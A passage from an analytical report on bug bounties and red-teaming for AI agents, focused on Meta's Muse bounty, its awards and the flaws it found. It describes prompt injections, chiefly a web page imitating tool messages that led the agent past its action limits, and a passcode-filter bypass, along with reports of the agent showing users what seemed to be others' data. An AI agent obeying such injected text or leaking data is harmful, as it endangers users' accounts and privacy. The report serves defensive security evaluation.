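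A sensible order is to start with automated tests before launch and repeat them after every update. The company's own engineers or invited experts should test the isolation boundary before it protects real users' data. A competition is most useful for a new type of agent, when nobody knows which techniques will work. The bounty can then cover the live product, where researchers may find attack routes that the earlier tests missed.

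### What bounties miss

Bounty researchers choose what to test, so they have reason to avoid features that pay poorly, need an expensive subscription or work only in a language they don't speak. A flaw in a dull settings page may get less attention than one in a new browser agent. OpenAI's campaigns that pay extra for flaws in new features can direct some effort to those features, but may draw researchers away from older ones.

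If nobody reports an injection in, say, the calendar tool, the company also can't tell whether the tool is safe or nobody tried to attack it. Competitions and automated attackers record failed attempts too. In the Arena, 130–160 people attacked most of the models, so a low success rate against one of them was unlikely to be due to a lack of interest. A bounty could get some of this information by asking researchers which features they tested and for how long, but few will keep careful records unless they are paid to.

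Bounties are also poor at finding unreliable attacks. A researcher working by hand may abandon an injection that fails 20 times, and OpenAI's 50% rule would probably exclude it anyway. An automated attacker can run it 1,000 times and find that it works 3% of the time.

A company that replaced its bounty with automated tests would lose the advantage of letting people choose what to attack. For example, Cathedral's route into Anthropic went through other companies' software, which a test of Claude alone would not have covered.

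### Comparing costs

No published figures show the cost per valid flaw for each method. Prizes came to about $3 per success in the agent red-teaming contest and $5 in the Arena, but most of those successes repeat the same ideas. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts in the Arena into 27 strategies, which works out at almost $1,500 in prizes per strategy. These figures exclude the cost of running the models and judging the attacks, and the time of participants who won nothing.

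Bounty awards don't include the cost of triage, which can be much larger than the award for a minor flaw. *GPT-Red* reports that training an automated attacker took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, but doesn't give the cost. OpenAI also uses attacks from this training to improve its models, so counting the whole cost as spending on finding flaws would be misleading.

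There is also little evidence of how much the methods overlap. GPT-Red and participants in the 2025 contests both found that text imitating a model's private reasoning can fool it, so a company might pay for the same technique more than once. To decide whether it needs both a bounty and an automated attacker, a company would need to know how many serious flaws each found that the other missed.

It could estimate this from its own records by running both on the same product for the same period. Suppose the bounty finds 20 distinct flaws and the automated attacker finds 30, with 6 in common. If the two searches are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find, the estimated total is:

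20 × 30 ÷ 6 = 100 flaws

Together the methods have found 44 of these, so about 56 remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both methods tend to find the easiest flaws first, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The company can make this calculation only if it records when a bounty report duplicates something its own tests had already found, instead of just closing the report.

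## A worked case: Meta's bounty for the Muse agent

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent for consumers, on 8 September 2026 and opened its bug bounty to the public the same day. On 2 November it disclosed five paid findings and the programme's totals, so outsiders can compare the advertised rewards with what Meta paid. The agent's security affects many people. Sensor Tower, a market research firm, estimated 2.8 million downloads in the first two weeks, and the total had passed 10 million by November, according to Reuters' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*.

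### What Muse does and how Meta contains it

Muse shops, books travel, sends email and makes payments for its user. It can connect to services such as email, Instagram and Facebook, and to a car or a home. If Meta hasn't built a connection to a service, Muse can often write its own. It works in the background, splits large jobs among subagents and builds its own tools. Meta's staff had used it since early 2026. Sheasha, a vice-president at Meta's AI division, admits that letting it run unattended "didn't always work out as planned".

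Meta's Rule of Two forbids agents from combining three properties without human supervision, and Muse has all three. Meta says it designed the system assuming that the agent may be under attack, and tried to limit the damage an attacker could do.

Each user gets a separate Linux virtual machine in Meta's cloud. It stores the user's data and the credentials for connected services, and the phone apps and website connect directly to it. Some data still leaves the machine, because Muse has to send text to the model for processing and also sends Meta technical data about how the system is running.

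Meta divides each virtual machine into two parts. The agent, its tools and the user's working files are in a sealed container called the runtime cell, while the security services and the more sensitive data are outside it. Even a program with full administrator rights inside the cell has only limited rights outside it. One of the security services runs separate models and classifiers that inspect the main model's inputs and outputs, partly to detect prompt injections.

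The agent uses surrogate tokens in place of passwords and payment details, so it never handles the real ones. Everything it sends to the outside world has to pass through a process called Sentinel, which the agent can't override. According to Mathrubhumi, Sentinel halts high-risk actions such as transferring money, completing a purchase or sending an email.

Muse's main model reads web pages itself, unlike the planning model in CaMeL, so Meta relies on the cell, the tokens and Sentinel to contain the agent after a successful prompt injection. An attacker who breaks out of the cell gains access to the rest of one user's virtual machine, but must also escape the virtual machine to threaten other users. The flaws that Fadilpašić reported in November gave researchers control of one user's machine but not anyone else's, and Meta fixed them before the researchers published.

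### What the rules pay for

The highest award on Meta's bounty site is up to $300,000 for escaping the virtual machine. Koebler quotes the Muse payout page, which lists such an escape under "Compromise of Meta production and users beyond Muse" and describes it as reaching Meta's production services or internal networks. The maximum for a prompt injection that affects one user is $130,000.

These two limits don't divide attacks in the same way. The limit for injections depends on how many users an attack affects, while the top category depends on what the attacker reaches. Some attacks are therefore hard to place from this wording alone:

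- **An attack that moves from one Muse user's machine to another's** affects more than one user, so the $130,000 limit shouldn't apply. But it may not reach Meta's production services, and the other victim isn't a user "beyond Muse".
- **A malicious page that hijacks thousands of agents separately** affects one user each time it works. Meta could apply the $130,000 limit, or a researcher could argue that the attack affects thousands of users.

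Meta's general *Payout guidelines*, as they stood two weeks before the launch, did not distinguish between single-user and cross-user attacks. For example, Meta offered up to $130,000 for access to private user content without specifying how many users' content an attacker had to reach. The same group of prices included up to $20,000 for triggering dangerous actions or modifying sensitive data, and up to $5,000 for "prompt smuggling".

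Meta pays up to $130,000 for hijacking one person's agent, the same maximum as for taking over a Facebook or Instagram account. OpenAI offers far more for an account takeover than for hijacking an agent.

All of these figures are maximums. Meta's triage team deducts money for mitigating factors, such as actions the victim has to take, and decides the amounts at its discretion. Meta says bonuses, including those for researchers with a good record, can raise an award by up to 30%. The minimum award is $500.

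Meta also says it pays for the "maximum security impact found internally", the worst outcome its own staff find when they investigate. So a researcher who has shown that a boundary fails doesn't need to collect other people's data to prove how serious the flaw is.

### The five disclosed awards

The table summarises the findings in Meta's disclosure, as eWEEK describes them.

| Finding | Award | Safeguard that failed | Who was at risk | Fix |
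|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication flaw | $300,000 | A check on who was making a request | Meta employees and engineers using test machines | Meta shut down the service and changed the check |
| Web page imitating tool messages | $90,000 | The model's ability to recognise its own tools' messages, and limits on its actions | Apparently one user at a time | Classifiers now detect the technique |
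| Passcode filter bypass | $90,000 | A filter that protects one-time passcodes in email | Apparently one user at a time | Corrected, without published details |
| Android flaw | $50,000 | Control over which pages the app opens with special privileges | A user with a malicious app on their phone | Corrected, without published details |
| Mac flaw | $1,000 | Protection of the automatic updater | A user whose computer the attacker could already access | Corrected, without published details |

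The authentication flaw was in the check on requests to the test machines, not in the model. These requests passed through a proxy, a program that receives and forwards traffic. The proxy added a header, a line of information attached to the request, and the authentication check trusted any request with that header. This was safe only as long as outsiders couldn't send a request with that header.

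Then Meta moved the system to a new setup with a second proxy layer. Requests from outside could now arrive with the trusted header, and the check accepted them. About four months before the launch, a researcher used this to reach access tokens and conversations on machines that Meta's employees and engineers were using. Meta removed the assumption that requests from a local source are trustworthy.

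This was a cross-user flaw, because one person's request reached other people's data. Meta paid as much for it as the maximum for a virtual machine escape, although the researcher apparently got in through a faulty check without having to escape from anything. Meta's policy of paying for the worst outcome it finds may explain the size of the award for a flaw in a test system. If the company had launched with the same check, the flaw might have exposed customers. Meta hasn't disclosed how many machines were exposed, what the tokens gave access to or whether it revoked them.

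**The imitated tool messages** are the only finding of the five that eWEEK calls a prompt injection. A malicious web page contained text that looked like messages from Muse's browsing tool, and the agent then took actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Ye and colleagues studied this kind of mistake, in which a model infers who is speaking from the style of the text. Meta paid about 69% of the maximum for an injection that affects one user. The published account gives no reason for the deduction.

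**The passcode filter** protects the short codes that banks and other services email to people when they log in or reset a password. A researcher found that specially formatted text could get past it. An attacker who controls the agent and can read these codes might be able to enter the victim's accounts at other companies. The attack would still be single-user, since it uses only what arrives in one person's mailbox, but the harm could extend well beyond Muse. That may be why the bypass earned as much as the injection, and 4.5 times Meta's usual $20,000 maximum for bypassing two-factor authentication.

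The two app flaws show how much an award depends on the access an attacker already has. On Android, a malicious app that the victim had installed could make Muse open an attacker's page in a privileged web view, a browser window inside the app, and potentially obtain Muse's credentials. On a Mac, an attacker who already had access to the computer could use Muse's updater to run code with Muse's privileges. Someone with that access can often do a lot of harm without Muse, so the flaw added little to the risk.

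### The test on 100 variations

After fixing the vulnerability to imitated tool messages, Meta reported that its classifiers detected the original technique and 100 variations. But the disclosure did not include a false-alarm rate or an independent check of the result.

A classifier that flagged every web page would also detect all 100 variations, so the result doesn't show whether Meta's classifiers are usable. A good test for false alarms would be a programming guide that shows what a browsing tool's messages look like.

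The value of the 100 variations also depends on who wrote them and how. If Meta generated them by rewording one page, they may all share features that a new attack would lack. The result would mean even less if Meta had also trained the classifiers on them.

A classifier also doesn't limit the harm from an injection it misses. The injection got the agent to take actions that other safeguards should have blocked, and eWEEK mentions no change to those safeguards. Meta could have changed them without announcing it. If it didn't, the attack is less likely to work, but an injection that gets past the classifier could still cause the same actions.

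### What the totals show

Meta has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings from more than 630 submissions. About 10% of submissions were therefore valid, and the average award was:

$1,200,000 ÷ 64 = $18,750

Meta's overall bounty program is a useful comparison. Meta's *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) gives the 2024 figures, and SecurityWeek's *Meta Paid Out $4 Million via Bug Bounty Program in 2025* (2025) gives the 2025 figures.

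| | Reports | Valid or rewarded | Share | Total paid | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Meta, 2024 | Nearly 10,000 | Nearly 600 | 6% | Over $2.3 million | About $3,800 |
| All of Meta, 2025 | About 13,000 | 800 | 6% | About $4 million | About $5,000 |
| Muse, to 2 November 2026 | More than 630 | 64 | 10% | About $1.2 million | About $18,750 |

The average award for Muse was nearly four times the 2025 average across Meta. Meta has paid about 30% as much in bounties for Muse as its whole bounty program paid in 2025, with about a twentieth as many reports.

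For researchers, the average per submission is more informative, because it includes the nine in ten that earned nothing. It was about $1,900 for Muse and $310 for all of Meta in 2025. Someone who wants to earn $100 an hour could spend up to 19 hours on each Muse submission, but only about three on an average submission to Meta in 2025. This assumes reports of average quality, and a skilled researcher would expect to do better.

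A few large awards raise the average substantially. The five disclosed awards totaled $531,000, or about 44% of the money. Awards for the other 59 findings totaled about $669,000, an average of about $11,300 each. The typical award could be even lower if some of those 59 were also large.

The 10% figure may overstate the share of the public's reports that have been valid. Meta ran the programme privately before the launch, and the totals include at least one finding from that period, the $300,000 flaw. Invited researchers usually have a good record, so they may have sent a higher share of valid reports than the public has since. Meta could settle this by publishing separate figures for the two periods.

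The totals also don't show how many of the 64 findings were prompt injections, so $18,750 can't be treated as the average bounty for one.

### A ratio that appears twice

Meta paid $300,000 for the flaw that exposed several people's data and $90,000 for the injection, a ratio of 3.33. OpenAI's two worked examples, $171,925 for exposing other people's conversations and $51,577 for taking over one account, have the same ratio. The matching ratios alone don't show that companies value a cross-user flaw at about three and a third times a single-user one.

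The match is probably a coincidence. OpenAI's examples are hypothetical, and their ratio comes from two round maximums, $100,000 and $30,000, which OpenAI multiplied by the same bonuses. Meta's figures are payments for real reports. One was the programme's maximum, and the other had an unexplained deduction. If Meta had paid the full $130,000 for the injection, its ratio would have been 2.3.

The ratio also depends on which awards are compared. It is 6 between the authentication flaw and the Android flaw, and 300 between the authentication flaw and the Mac flaw, although the Android and Mac flaws also affect one user at a time. The flaws differ in how they work, what the victim has to do and what the attacker gains, so the gap in any of these pairs can't be due to reach alone. Testing the effect of reach would require many awards for flaws that differ only in reach. Meta's other 59 awards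 might include some suitable pairs, but the company hasn't published them.

### The severity rating that Meta lowered

An internal Meta incident report first gave a SEV-2 rating to the flaw that could expose the emails and files in a user's virtual machine. Meta lowered the rating to SEV-3 in September, and a spokesperson later confirmed that the original rating was a mistake, according to Asianet Newsable.

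News reports differ on how serious a SEV-2 is. Asianet Newsable calls it Meta's second-highest rating, while a Reuters story in The Straits Times calls it the third-highest of five. Reuters is probably right. Intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), in an item about an unrelated incident at Meta in March, describes Severity 1 as the second-highest level. The site is a weak source by itself, but its description fits a five-point scale that starts at SEV-0. On that scale, Meta lowered the flaw from the third-highest level to the fourth.

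The lower rating is defensible because the victim had to ask Muse to process a malicious link and then select "allow" on a prompt with a security notice. Microsoft's severity ratings and Meta's own rules for mobile apps also take such steps into account.

But the argument depends on users understanding the notice. Meta responded to the report by making its warnings about malicious sites clearer and more prominent, which suggests it thought the original could have been better. Someone who asks an agent to summarise a page and then sees a permission request may think approving it is part of the task. Meta could test this by showing the request to ordinary users and counting how many approve it. If most do, the extra click should barely lower the severity.

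### Escapes fixed before launch

The most serious known flaws in Muse may be the virtual machine escapes that Meta's own engineers found in the weeks before the launch. Koebler reports that the problem reached Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. The reporting relies on an anonymous source at the company and on internal documents, including a post in which executives describe a "sudden spike in reported KVM escapes". KVM is the part of Linux that runs the virtual machines.

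At least one of the flaws was related to a weakness in KVM that became public in July. Many companies use KVM, so people who have never looked at Muse can discover a way out of its virtual machines. Meta then has to install a fix before attackers adapt the discovery to Muse, and the bounty has little effect on how much time Meta gets.

The work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". The teams fixed the flaws, reduced what Muse agents could reach, and restricted the network addresses that the host computers could contact. If an attacker found another escape and reached a host, these restrictions would limit which other systems they could reach from it.

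Koebler's source described some of the work as "half-baked protections being rushed out" so that the launch could go ahead, and said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. A Meta spokesperson told Koebler the company was "proud of the work we've done to make it safe, secure and private". Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch isn't necessarily unusual. The executives' post is good evidence that the escapes existed and that Meta treated them as urgent, but the prediction of a breach is one person's account of what colleagues believe.

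The episode also helps explain the $300,000 maximum. Meta knew from its own work that its most important boundary could fail, and engineers were apparently still strengthening that boundary when the company launched the product. A single outside report of another escape could easily be worth $300,000 to Meta.

### Leaks that don't fit the price list

Some complaints about Muse since its launch involve other people's data but no attack. Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour by the agent. Some had received messages that seemed meant for someone else. Muse gave one of them the balances of two bank accounts. He wrote that he had never connected a bank account or discussed banking with it, and feared he was seeing another person's information.

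Meta called the examples "isolated incidents" and said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations. Hallucination is a plausible explanation because a model can invent a bank balance. But separate virtual machines don't rule out a real mix-up, since Muse sends data outside them for the model to process. Meta could check by searching its records for a user whose accounts had those balances on that day. Triagers need to make the same check when a researcher claims that an injection revealed a stranger's details.

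Shared Muse conversations caused a confirmed exposure of personal and business information. Muse let users create a public page from a conversation and put the conversation's title in the page's web address. Public records of internet addresses listed many of these pages, so anyone could search for them. The security company Claroc found more than 6,800 addresses with one query, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Under Fire After Researchers Uncover 6,800 Share Links*. Claroc opened a few hundred and found a loan application, part of a bank account number and internal business documents.

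On 20 October Meta confirmed that it had paused sharing while it reviewed the findings. It said that shared pages had always been open to anyone with the link, and that it had opened the bounty so that researchers could raise different scenarios. The exposure affected many users at once, but nobody hijacked an agent, and the pages had no access check to bypass. It therefore does not clearly fit any category in a price list based on injections and escapes, even though it exposed real customers' documents. The $300,000 flaw, as far as Meta has disclosed, exposed only test machines.
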